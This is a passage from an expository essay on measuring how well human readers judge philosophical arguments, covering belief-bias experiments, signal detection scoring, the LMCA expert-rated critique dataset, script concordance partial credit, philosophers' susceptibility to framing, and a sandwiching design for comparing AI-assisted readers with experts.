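To prevent this, the tester crosses the two factors, so that half of the flawed arguments and half of the clean ones have welcome conclusions, and the rest have unwelcome ones. A reader who rejects exactly the arguments whose conclusions they dislike then flags half of the flawed arguments and half of the clean ones. Their d′ is correctly 0, but their overall c is also 0, which makes them look unbiased. The bias appears only when the tester calculates c separately for welcome and unwelcome conclusions. The difference between the two values measures belief bias.

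Readers differ in which conclusions they welcome, so the tester has to ask each of them what they think about free will, promises to the dead and so on, and needs arguments on both sides of every question. When the flaw is a conclusion stronger than its premises support, the flawed version and its twin have different conclusions, and readers may welcome one but not the other. This comparison therefore works better with a flaw in the middle of the argument, as in the circular version of the argument about Sam.

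The classic experiments with this crossed design used syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students short passages on topics such as police dogs and smoking, and asked whether a conclusion followed. In one example, the premises were, in effect, that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. These premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. Students also tended to accept the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is obviously true but doesn't follow, since every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette.

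The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of conclusion:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. In the second, students who saw only the bare premises did much the same, which showed that the long passages had not caused this. In the third, the researchers told students twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. The students answered correctly about 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 43% of the time when they conflicted.

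Evans and colleagues also recorded the students' explanations. Of the students who explained themselves in the second experiment, 25 mentioned both premises when discussing a valid but unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them accepted it. Of the 23 who did not mention both, only five accepted it. This is some evidence that explanations reflect how people reason, but the researchers thought some were rationalisations of a verdict the student had already reached. A philosophy reader who dislikes a conclusion can usually think of some objection afterwards, so an explanation has to identify the planted flaw to earn credit.

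### A shifted threshold or closer reading?

Whether people believed a conclusion affected their judgments of invalid arguments more than their judgments of valid ones. One explanation that Evans and colleagues consider is that people accept conclusions they already believe and check the logic only when they don't. If so, they should be better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they disbelieve the conclusion. Alternatively, belief may only shift people's threshold for accepting an argument, without affecting how well they tell valid from invalid.

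The two explanations are easy to confuse. With a neutral threshold, someone with a constant d′ of 1.5 for telling valid arguments from invalid ones accepts 77% of the valid arguments and 23% of the invalid ones, a gap of about 55 percentage points. If believable conclusions make them more lenient, they might accept 96% and 60%, a gap of 36 points. Anyone who compares only these gaps will wrongly conclude that this person reasons worse about believable conclusions. Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2015) warn that the same mistake can occur in research on memory, perception and lie detection.

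In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that research on belief bias had made this mistake for decades. They collected confidence ratings, found that the ROC curves were bent, and concluded that belief shifts people's response bias without changing their accuracy. According to *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), this called every existing theory of the effect into question. Defenders of an earlier model replied that the curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most of these experiments, and that the model fits the old data well.

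Calculating d′ from the published percentages doesn't resolve the dispute. In the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, d′ is about 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, so people seem to have reasoned better about the unbelievable ones. But if impressions of valid arguments vary more than impressions of invalid ones, a more lenient threshold alone can lower d′, as in the example above. The percentages are also averages over many people, each of whom saw only one argument of each kind.

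Later work mostly supports the threshold explanation. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) defends it with a more elaborate signal-detection model. But *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes a 2013 study by Trippas and others in which belief also affected accuracy when people of higher cognitive ability had unlimited time to judge complex syllogisms. A serious philosophy test has roughly the same conditions, so a tester should calculate both d′ and c separately for welcome and unwelcome arguments rather than assume that belief affects only one of them. Splitting the results this way leaves half as many arguments for each estimate, so it works better for groups than for individuals.

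### Everyday arguments

Logic determines whether a syllogism is valid, but most philosophical arguments are less neatly structured. The closest evidence on how people judge such arguments comes from a study of political ones. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then had them rate a 75-word argument for or against each. Some arguments gave good evidence, some relied on a well-known figure's endorsement, and some contained a passage that supported the opposite conclusion. People rated the good arguments highest and the appeals to authority lowest, and they preferred arguments that agreed with their own views.

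In a later paper covering three experiments, two of the same researchers again found that belief mattered more than argument quality. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that agreement had roughly three times the effect of quality. In the third experiment, the inconsistent arguments for the left and the right used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants still preferred the version that matched their own politics.

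The three-to-one ratio depends on the materials. It would have been smaller if the bad arguments had been worse or people had cared less about the topics. The design is still useful for a philosophy test, and it helps settle whether to ask for beliefs before or after the ratings. Asking for them first might have suggested to participants that their beliefs should affect their ratings, so in the second experiment half of them rated the arguments first. The order made no apparent difference.

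The scoring method also affected the result in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023). The original ratings showed no sign that people with stronger beliefs were better or worse at telling good arguments from bad. When Deans-Browne and Singmann reduced the ratings to two categories and applied signal detection theory, discrimination improved as beliefs got stronger. A tester should choose the scoring method before seeing the results, since the same ratings can support different conclusions about the readers.

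It can be reasonable to let prior belief affect a judgement. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, point out that theories that treat reasoning as probabilistic do not need to contrast logic with belief. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are, so the premises together can be no more probable than the conclusion. Someone who gives the conclusion a 5% chance of being true must give the premises at most a 5% chance of all being true. They are right to suspect a false premise, even if they cannot say which one.

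Readers who disbelieve a premise or the conclusion should not infer from that alone that the conclusion fails to follow. The instructions should therefore ask whether the argument's reasons support its conclusion, and ask separately whether the reader believes the premises and the conclusion. This works well for equivocations and quantifier shifts, but less well for suppressed premises, because a reader who accepts the missing premise has a reasonable excuse for not noticing that it is missing.

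### The Argument Evaluation Test

Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the best-known test of this kind, the Argument Evaluation Test, in 1997. In each of its 23 items, a man called Dale states a belief and gives a reason for it, a critic objects, and Dale replies. Readers take the factual claims as true and rate the strength of Dale's reply from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). They separately say how far they agree with Dale's original belief.

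The test has no planted flaws. The standard of quality for each item is the median rating given by eight experts, whom Deans-Browne and colleagues identify as experts in philosophy. Stanovich and West then used regression, a method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. For each reader, the equation is

ratingᵢ = a + b₁ × qualityᵢ + b₂ × beliefᵢ + errorᵢ

where i runs over the items, quality is the experts' median and belief is the reader's own agreement with Dale. A high b₁ means that the reader's ratings follow the experts' even after allowing for what the reader believes. A b₂ near zero means that belief adds little. Testers usually put both factors on a common scale first, so that they can compare the two weights.

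Planted flaws can take the place of the experts' medians. The tester sets quality to 1 for a clean argument and 0 for its flawed twin, and belief to 1 for a welcome conclusion and 0 for an unwelcome one. Suppose a reader's average ratings on a ten-point scale are:

| | Unwelcome conclusion | Welcome conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed argument | 3 | 5 |
| Clean argument | 4 | 6 |

Removing the flaw raises the rating by 1 and a welcome conclusion raises it by 2, so b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2. This reader can tell good arguments from bad ones, but agreeing with the conclusion affects the rating twice as much. With equal numbers of arguments in all four cells, each effect can be estimated separately. The original test doesn't guarantee this balance. If a reader agrees with Dale mostly where Dale argues well, the regression can't easily separate the two effects.

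Dale's replies are also very short. Muenchow, Richter and colleagues, who study how students evaluate scientific texts, regard the test as well established for measuring belief bias, but they knew of no established method for testing how well people evaluate informal arguments in longer scientific texts. An AI-written philosophical essay presents the same difficulty, because the reader first has to work out what the argument is.

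The experts' medians have drawn objections too. In the last item, Dale wants the government to keep developing a fuel-efficient jet engine. The critic replies that finishing it will cost over $2 billion and save only $1.5 billion, and Dale answers that stopping would waste the $4 billion already spent. In *How to test rationality?*, a thread on The Philosophy Forum, the original poster calls Dale's answer a textbook sunk-cost fallacy, since the money is gone whatever the government does, and says it deserves a 1. The experts' median was 1.5, and according to the thread, Stanovich and West's participants gave it an average of 1.93.

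When eight experts give whole-number ratings, a median of 1.5 means that four chose "very weak" and four chose something higher. Some items mentioned in the thread have a median of 2.5, meaning half the experts rated the reply weak or very weak and half rated it strong or very strong. A reader who agrees with either half still differs from the official standard by at least half a point.

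## Expert panels as a substitute for an answer key

A median rating of 2.5 in the Argument Evaluation Test shows that the eight experts disagreed, but not by how much. They could have given four 2s and four 3s, or four 1s and four 4s. A tester who wants to score readers against experts therefore needs each expert's individual rating, recorded before the experts talk to one another. The tester can then use the average as the reference rating and the spread to help judge how far to trust it.

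The most thorough set of expert ratings for philosophical arguments is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that Cooper and colleagues built and use to test AI models. It contains short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. A tester could give human readers the same critiques and score the readers in the same way.

### Rating a critique

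LMCA's raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
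| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The product of a critique's centrality and strength estimates how much of a position the critique refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each independently have a 50% chance of being true and that either would be enough for Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X lowers Z to 50%, a cut of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves the rater's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 1/6. Raters start from this product when they choose the overall score, then adjust it for insight, errors and padding. The researchers compare only the product because raters often couldn't tell whether a critique made a weak attack on a central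 claim or a strong attack on a minor one.

The rubric also has rules for cases that would otherwise divide raters. An appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength. Neither does merely saying that a policy could have downsides, because its supporters already know that. If the position being critiqued is ambiguous, raters give the most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

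One of the positions in the dataset is an argument about the is–ought gap, the supposed impossibility of deriving a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises. In paraphrase:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look descriptive, since one reports a belief and the other says that certain beliefs are true. One critique replies that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another replies that the "ought" is in premise 2, because that premise implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. Three raters scored both critiques:

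| | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The 'ought' is in premise 1" | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.05 |
| "The 'ought' is in premise 2" | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The critique of premise 1 fails because someone can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has such a duty while thinking that he doesn't, or that there are no moral duties at all. But the mistake is easy to make. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave this critique an overall score of 0.9.

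The two critiques make a good test item because they reach the same conclusion, that the argument fails to bridge the gap. Agreeing with that conclusion gives a reader no reason to prefer either critique, so they have to follow the reasoning to rank them correctly.

Raters score each critique before seeing anyone else's scores. Apart from some early ratings, they also don't see where a critique came from, although the style often reveals that an AI wrote it. When a rater later changes a score, the dataset also keeps the original, which is important because only the first ratings are independent.

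### How closely the raters agreed

To check the ratings, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. The raters then discussed their disagreements in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. They were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average. This distance is a weighted average of the gaps on each dimension, with half the weight on the overall score. Before the discussion, the raters' distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models the researchers tested, had a distance of 0.169.

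Discussion may not fully explain this. Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked most of her own ratings before she saw anyone else's. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, so a second careful reading achieved most of the gain one could hope for from the meetings. (She could also consult AI ratings at this stage, but felt that they helped much less than rereading.) A tester who can't hold long meetings could ask each expert to rate everything twice. The figures after discussion probably make the panel look better than it is, because the final average includes the raters' own final scores, and people who argue for eight hours may converge for social reasons whatever their instructions.

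Most large disagreements arose because raters had interpreted the position or the critique differently, or because they disagreed about how much detail a critique needs before it counts as a refutation. Some disagreements were about whether a line of argument worked at all. Gaps in the correctness scores often arose only because a rater had misjudged the proportion of true statements, which was easy to fix.

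By the end, all but three of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one of the three, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about a critique of the view that only interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests the two are equally unfree to walk. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison.

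The last dispute concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether the proposal already accounted for this objection. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts people's choices and has decided that equality matters more.

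The validation is some evidence that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. In one case the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. But the six raters had similar interests and several worked together on the project. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

### The size of the panel and the ceiling

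LMCA exists in two versions whose numbers are easy to confuse. The version in the 2025 paper has 951 critiques with 1,458 ratings. The later release has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Neither version has a full panel for every item. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and that other researchers rated some of them as well. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques have only one, and a reader's score on those items measures agreement with a single person.

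The later release scores an AI model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. The makers estimate from the agreement between raters that a perfect judge would reach a correlation of about 0.85. A perfect judge would fall short of 1 because the experts' ratings contain noise that no judge can predict. For example, an expert who gives a critique 0.6 today might give it 0.5 next month. The 2025 paper does not include the 0.85 estimate.

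A standard formula from test theory relates the ceiling to the noise. If the errors in the reference ratings are random, then

ceiling = √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in the reference ratings that reflects real differences in quality. A ceiling of 0.85 corresponds to a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72, so roughly 28% of the variation would be noise. Someone who scores 0.80 on such a test is much closer to perfect than the number suggests.

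Adding experts raises the ceiling because their random errors partly cancel out. If one expert's ratings have reliability r, the average of k experts has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.72, two experts per critique would raise the ceiling to about 0.91, and four would raise it to about 0.95. A tester with a limited budget may do better to have four experts rate the same 100 critiques than to have one expert rate 400.

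Like kappa, these formulas cannot detect a mistake that all the experts share. If every rater undervalues one type of objection, the estimated ceiling goes up, and a reader who values such objections correctly loses marks.

### Scoring a reader by ranking errors

If readers are scored by how far their ratings are from the experts', they can improve their scores without understanding the critiques any better. Suppose that experts rate every critique either 0 or 1, and that a reader puts each critique on the correct side 80% of the time. If the reader also answers 0 or 1, their average squared error is 0.20. If they answer 0.17 and 0.83 instead, it falls to 0.16. A reader can also score well by always giving the average rating. On LMCA the average overall score is a little over 0.3, and in 2025 only a few of the leading AI models had a lower squared error than they would have got by giving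 every item that score.

Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a measure called the weighted pairwise ranking error, which depends only on how the reader orders critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques, the penalty is zero if the reader prefers the same one as the expert, the difference between the expert's two ratings if the reader prefers the other one, and half that difference if the reader rates the two equally. The score for a position is the average penalty over all its pairs, and the final score is the average over positions.

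For example, suppose an expert and two readers rate three critiques of one position:

| | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Reader 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Reader 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Reader 1 gets only the pair B and C wrong, which adds 0.45 − 0.43 = 0.02 to their total. Averaged over the three pairs, their error is 0.02 / 3, or about 0.007. Reader 2 makes the same mistake but also prefers C to A, which adds another 0.90 − 0.43 = 0.47, so their error is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.163. Someone who gave all three critiques the same rating, which they could do without reading them, would be charged half of every difference and have an error of 0.157, slightly lower than Reader 2's. Counting wrong pairs would give Reader 1 one mistake and Reader 2 two, which would make them look much more alike.

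The weighting suits contested ratings. When an expert sees only a small difference, as between B and C, the order matters less and is also less certain, since the expert might easily have reversed it on another day. The measure also ignores how generous a reader is, so someone who rates everything between 0.6 and 0.8 can still get a perfect score.

Random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 dataset, and GPT-5 had an error of 0.080. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.050 in a small test. On the validation set, the human raters' first ratings had errors between 0.007 and 0.024 relative to the final average, but these figures are very uncertain because there were so few critiques.

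One drawback of the measure is that it requires several critiques of each position, some good and some bad, and many positions in LMCA have only one critique or only bad ones. The size of the error also depends on how widely the expert's ratings are spread, so testers can't compare scores from tests with different material unless they first divide each error by the largest possible error (0.313 in the example). Finally, the measure only checks the order of the critiques, so a reader could get a perfect score on three bad critiques while believing that all of them are devastating.

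### A panel that agreed less

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) found much less agreement on a different philosophical task. AI models proposed counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying. After each counterexample, a model revised the definition, and the process repeated. Five people judged whether 60 of the counterexamples, all from Claude Opus 4.5, were valid, meaning that the definition got the case wrong. The judges were the paper's two authors (a philosopher and a linguist) and three graduate students in philosophy.

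The human raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, while Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, accepted 60%. Each of the five raters' verdicts on the 60 items was compared with the model's, giving 300 comparisons. The verdicts differed in 108 of them, and in 96 of those the model accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. Drucker and Mahowald therefore treat the model's acceptance rates as upper limits.

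The human raters also disagreed with one another. Each pair agreed on between 57% and 78% of the items, and Cohen's kappa for the ten pairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Some items were easy. For example, everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game as a counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. Other items divided the raters, such as the definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong, where the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted it, one thought this was an accusation and the definition covered it, and one thought the definition was ambiguous.

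Several things could explain why LMCA's raters agreed more. One is that a counterexample depends on a verdict about a case. To decide whether children's make-believe refutes a definition of "game" that requires rules, a rater has to decide whether make-believe is a game, and four of the five thought it isn't. That is closer to judging a conclusion than an argument, so the low agreement on counterexamples is roughly what Cooper and colleagues would predict.

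The answer format also affects agreement. LMCA's raters could give a borderline critique 0.5, while Drucker and Mahowald's had to accept or reject it, so two people with almost the same opinion could give opposite answers. LMCA also has a long rubric and includes many plainly bad critiques, along with carefully written ones that are almost always strong. Experts agree more easily on such a mixture than on 60 counterexamples from the same model. The statistics aren't comparable either, since kappa corrects for chance agreement and LMCA's distances do not. When two raters each accept 32% of items, an agreement of 70% gives a kappa of only about 0.31. To find out which of these differences matters most, a study would need to have the same people do both tasks.

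A panel can be useful even when its individual members show low agreement. The average kappa for the ten pairs is about 0.27. If we treat that as an approximation of a single rater's reliability, the average verdict of all five has a reliability of about 0.64 and a ceiling of about 0.80. Seven such raters would raise the ceiling to about 0.85. But the tester would have to use the proportion of experts who accepted each item. If the tester turned a three-to-two vote into a "correct" answer, a reader who sided with two of the five experts would get no credit.

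### Partial credit for minority answers

Medical educators have a scoring method for questions on which experts disagree. In a script concordance test, a trainee reads about a patient, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The trainee then says how the new information affects the diagnosis or treatment, on a scale from −2 (nearly rules it out) to +2 (nearly settles it). A panel of doctors answers the same questions, and each answer earns

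credit = number of panellists who chose it / number who chose the most popular answer

In an example from *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, six of ten panellists choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. A trainee gets 6/6 = 1 point for answering +1, 3/6 = 0.5 for +2, and 1/6, or about 0.17, for 0. Under the same scoring, a reader in the make-believe case would get full credit for rejecting the counterexample and 1/4 for accepting it.

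The method could work for philosophy with little change. The reader would see an argument and then a new objection, and rate how much the objection weakens the argument. Some evidence suggests that the medical scores reflect skill. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, third-year medical students averaged 64.0%, fourth-year students 68.9%, and 13 general practitioners 70.4%. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation within each student year, which was about 8 points.

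Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage make the most serious criticism in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. They reanalysed earlier results and found that people could greatly increase their scores by never choosing the ends of the scale. Someone who chose the midpoint every time would have outscored most people who took the test honestly. They conclude that nobody should use this kind of partial credit.

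For example, suppose that on half the questions, five experts say an objection weakens the argument, four say it makes no difference and one says it strengthens the argument, and that on the other half the numbers for "weakens" and "strengthens" are reversed. A reader who always answers "no difference" earns 4/5 = 0.80 on every question. A reader who tries to work out the direction, and gets it right 70% of the time, earns 1 point when right and 0.2 when wrong, for an average of 0.76. The scoring can also be logically inconsistent, which is another problem that Lineberry and colleagues raised. In this example, "weakens" and "strengthens" both earn credit on the same question, although they can't both be right.

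*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky et al., 2018) looked for this strategy in three real tests. It found that people at every level of training avoided the ends of the scale, but found no sign that anyone answered 0 throughout. This is reassuring about past scores, but it doesn't show that the strategy would fail if people knew about it. A tester could calculate the score the best constant answer would get and report how far each reader's score exceeds it. They could also replace questions until no constant answer does well.

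The choice of panel also affects the scores. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same answers from 985 students against three panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of junior doctors in training, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced ones. The experienced physicians may have given better answers, or students may think more like people who were recently students. In philosophy, a similar gap could appear between a panel of graduate students and a panel of professors, or between panels from two departments with different traditions.

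The makers of a philosophy test cannot check the panel's judgments against later findings, as doctors sometimes can with a diagnosis, so they need some other reason to think that the panel's members are good judges.

### Are philosophers good judges?

Philosophers have argued for years about whether their training protects them from bias. The best-known evidence that it doesn't comes from *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), in which philosophers and non-philosophers judged hypothetical moral cases in different orders. The order affected both groups by similar amounts. It also affected whether philosophers then endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of them endorsed it.

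In a larger follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One case involved flipping a switch to divert a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. The other involved saving the five by either pushing someone in front of the boxcar or dropping someone through a trapdoor. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally good or bad when they saw the switch case first, and 56% when they saw it second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups of philosophers could be due to chance.

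Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the risky option when the description said how many people would die, but only 32% did when an equivalent description said how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Half the participants were told to reflect and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce either effect. Unlike in 2012, the order of the cases had no clear effect on whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect.

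Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that experiments like the one from 2012 don't show what they seem to. Philosophers have known these cases for years, so if they had settled views they would report them, and the order of the cases would make no difference. Those whose answers changed may have been distracted, or may never have formed an opinion. They may also have known that they were undecided, in which case they wouldn't have relied on those reactions in their own work. Rini adds that the effects involved only a minority of philosophers, and that philosophical skill may be less about having better intuitions than about using them better, for example by discarding the shaky ones.

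The follow-up partly answers this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether they already had stable opinions about the cases, and those who said yes were just as susceptible to the order of the cases as those who said no. But the subgroups were fairly small, and each philosopher took the test only once. Rini would prefer to question the same philosophers at two different times, ask how confident they are, and let them answer "no settled view". That would show whether people change their minds about judgements they had considered secure.

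More recent results are mixed. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, the framings influenced both groups. The effect looked smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers did seem to resist one framing that influenced laypeople, in which a question about diverting a shark mentioned either the swimmers this would save or the fisherman it would kill. However, one of the researchers acknowledged that the philosophers' advantage there was statistically fragile. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that any advantage philosophers have must be established one bias at a time, because nobody can predict by reflection alone where it will appear.

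All these experiments asked people for verdicts on cases. Rating arguments, as a panellist might, is a different task, and there is less evidence about it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than other groups, including schoolteachers. But de Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites two studies in which theist philosophers were more favourable to arguments for God's existence and atheist philosophers to arguments against it. These are only correlations, so some philosophers may hold their religious views because of how they assess the arguments.

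It seems reasonable, then, to use philosophers as panellists without assuming that they are free of the biases the test is meant to detect in readers. Each panellist should see the items in a different random order. In LMCA's validation set the critiques came in a fixed order, so an order effect could have pushed several raters in the same direction and looked like agreement. Panellists should also rate some items again months later, as Rini's proposal suggests, and say what they think of each conclusion. The tester can then choose a panel with people on both sides of each question and check whether the two sides rate the items differently. If they do, an average would mostly reflect how many panellists came from each side, so it would be better to score each reader against the two sides separately.

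## Comparing AI-assisted readers with experts

People who read AI-written philosophy can usually ask an AI to assess the argument. A tester may therefore want to know how well people judge arguments with that help, and whether it brings their verdicts closer to an expert panel's. AI safety researchers already have a design called sandwiching for this kind of comparison.

The idea comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), a post by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The AI is "sandwiched" between two groups of people, one less capable than the AI at some task and one more capable. Researchers look for ways to help the first group reach the second group's judgements. In one of Cotra's examples, experts in economics or physics train a model to answer long questions about their field, and people who know very little about the field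 try to match the result. They might use AI explanations of technical terms, or split a hard question among many people.

Cotra wanted researchers to practise for a time when AI systems know more than anyone and no experts are left to catch mistakes. In a sandwiching experiment the experts still exist, so researchers can check whether the less knowledgeable group was right to trust its own conclusions. This works only if the experts don't help that group reach them, and Cotra agreed with a commenter under the post who argued that the experts should be completely absent until the end.

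Sandwiching was designed to test methods of helping people. To test the people themselves, the tester gives everyone the same help and compares how well each person uses it.

### A philosophical version

Suppose a tester has 100 AI-written arguments, each followed by an objection, and asks whether the objection defeats the argument. A panel of philosophers answers first, and the tester keeps their verdicts secret until the scoring. Another AI also gives a verdict on each objection, with reasons. The test then has four arms:

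| Arm | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|
| Reader alone | The reader, before seeing the AI's verdict |
| Reader with the AI | The same reader, after seeing the AI's verdict and questioning it |
| AI alone | The AI, asked once before the test starts |
| Expert panel | Each expert in turn, scored against the other experts |

The main outcome is the share of objections on which a verdict matches the panel's majority. The last arm gives a rough ceiling.

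Using the same readers for the first two arms shows the AI's effect on each person, but people who have written down an answer may be reluctant to change it. The alternative is to use separate groups. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a simulation of court work, participants with and without an AI assistant worked in separate rooms, and neither group knew about the other condition.

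### The deference baseline

Suppose the AI's verdict matches the panel's on 80 of the 100 objections. Someone who accepts every AI verdict without reading anything will also score 80%. This is the deference baseline, and a reader who scores no higher has added nothing to the AI's accuracy. In the table, "right" means "in agreement with the panel":

| | AI right (80 items) | AI wrong (20 items) | Total |
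|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's verdict | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Careful reader | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Always rejects the AI's verdict | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The first two readers have the same total, but if the tester scores only the AI's 20 errors, the careful reader gets 12 right and the deferential one gets none. The person who always disagrees with the AI gets all 20, though, so the tester also has to score the AI's correct verdicts, just as a planted-flaw test scores the clean twins. The careful reader rejects 60% of the AI's errors and 15% of its correct verdicts, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. The other two treat errors and correct verdicts alike, so they show no skill.

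Whether a reader beats the baseline also depends on how good the AI is. If the AI is right with probability a, and a reader rejects a share h of its errors and a share f of its correct verdicts, then

reader's accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than a only if h/f > a/(1 − a). A reader has to be more than four times as likely to reject an error as a correct verdict if the AI is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time. A reader who rejects 60% of errors and 10% of correct verdicts scores 84% with the first AI, four points above the baseline. With the second, the same reader scores 88.5%, which is 6.5 points below the baseline, although their skill hasn't changed. A tester should therefore use h and f to measure the reader's skill, and compare the reader's score with the baseline to decide whether they improve on that AI.

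Small leads over the baseline are also weak evidence, because they depend entirely on the items where the reader overrules the AI. A reader who overrules it 20 times and is right 14 times scores 88%, but a reader with only a 50% chance of being right each time would do at least that well in about 6% of tests.

### The first experiment

The first sandwiching experiment seemed very encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people a chatbot that was often wrong and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialised exams. The other was about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to search. The results were:

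| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, plain prompt | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but each column rests on only four people. Each group originally had five, and the researchers dropped one from each for doing too well without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). That made sense for their purpose, because the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment have to know less than the AI. A test of readers can't exclude people who do well without help, because it is supposed to find them.

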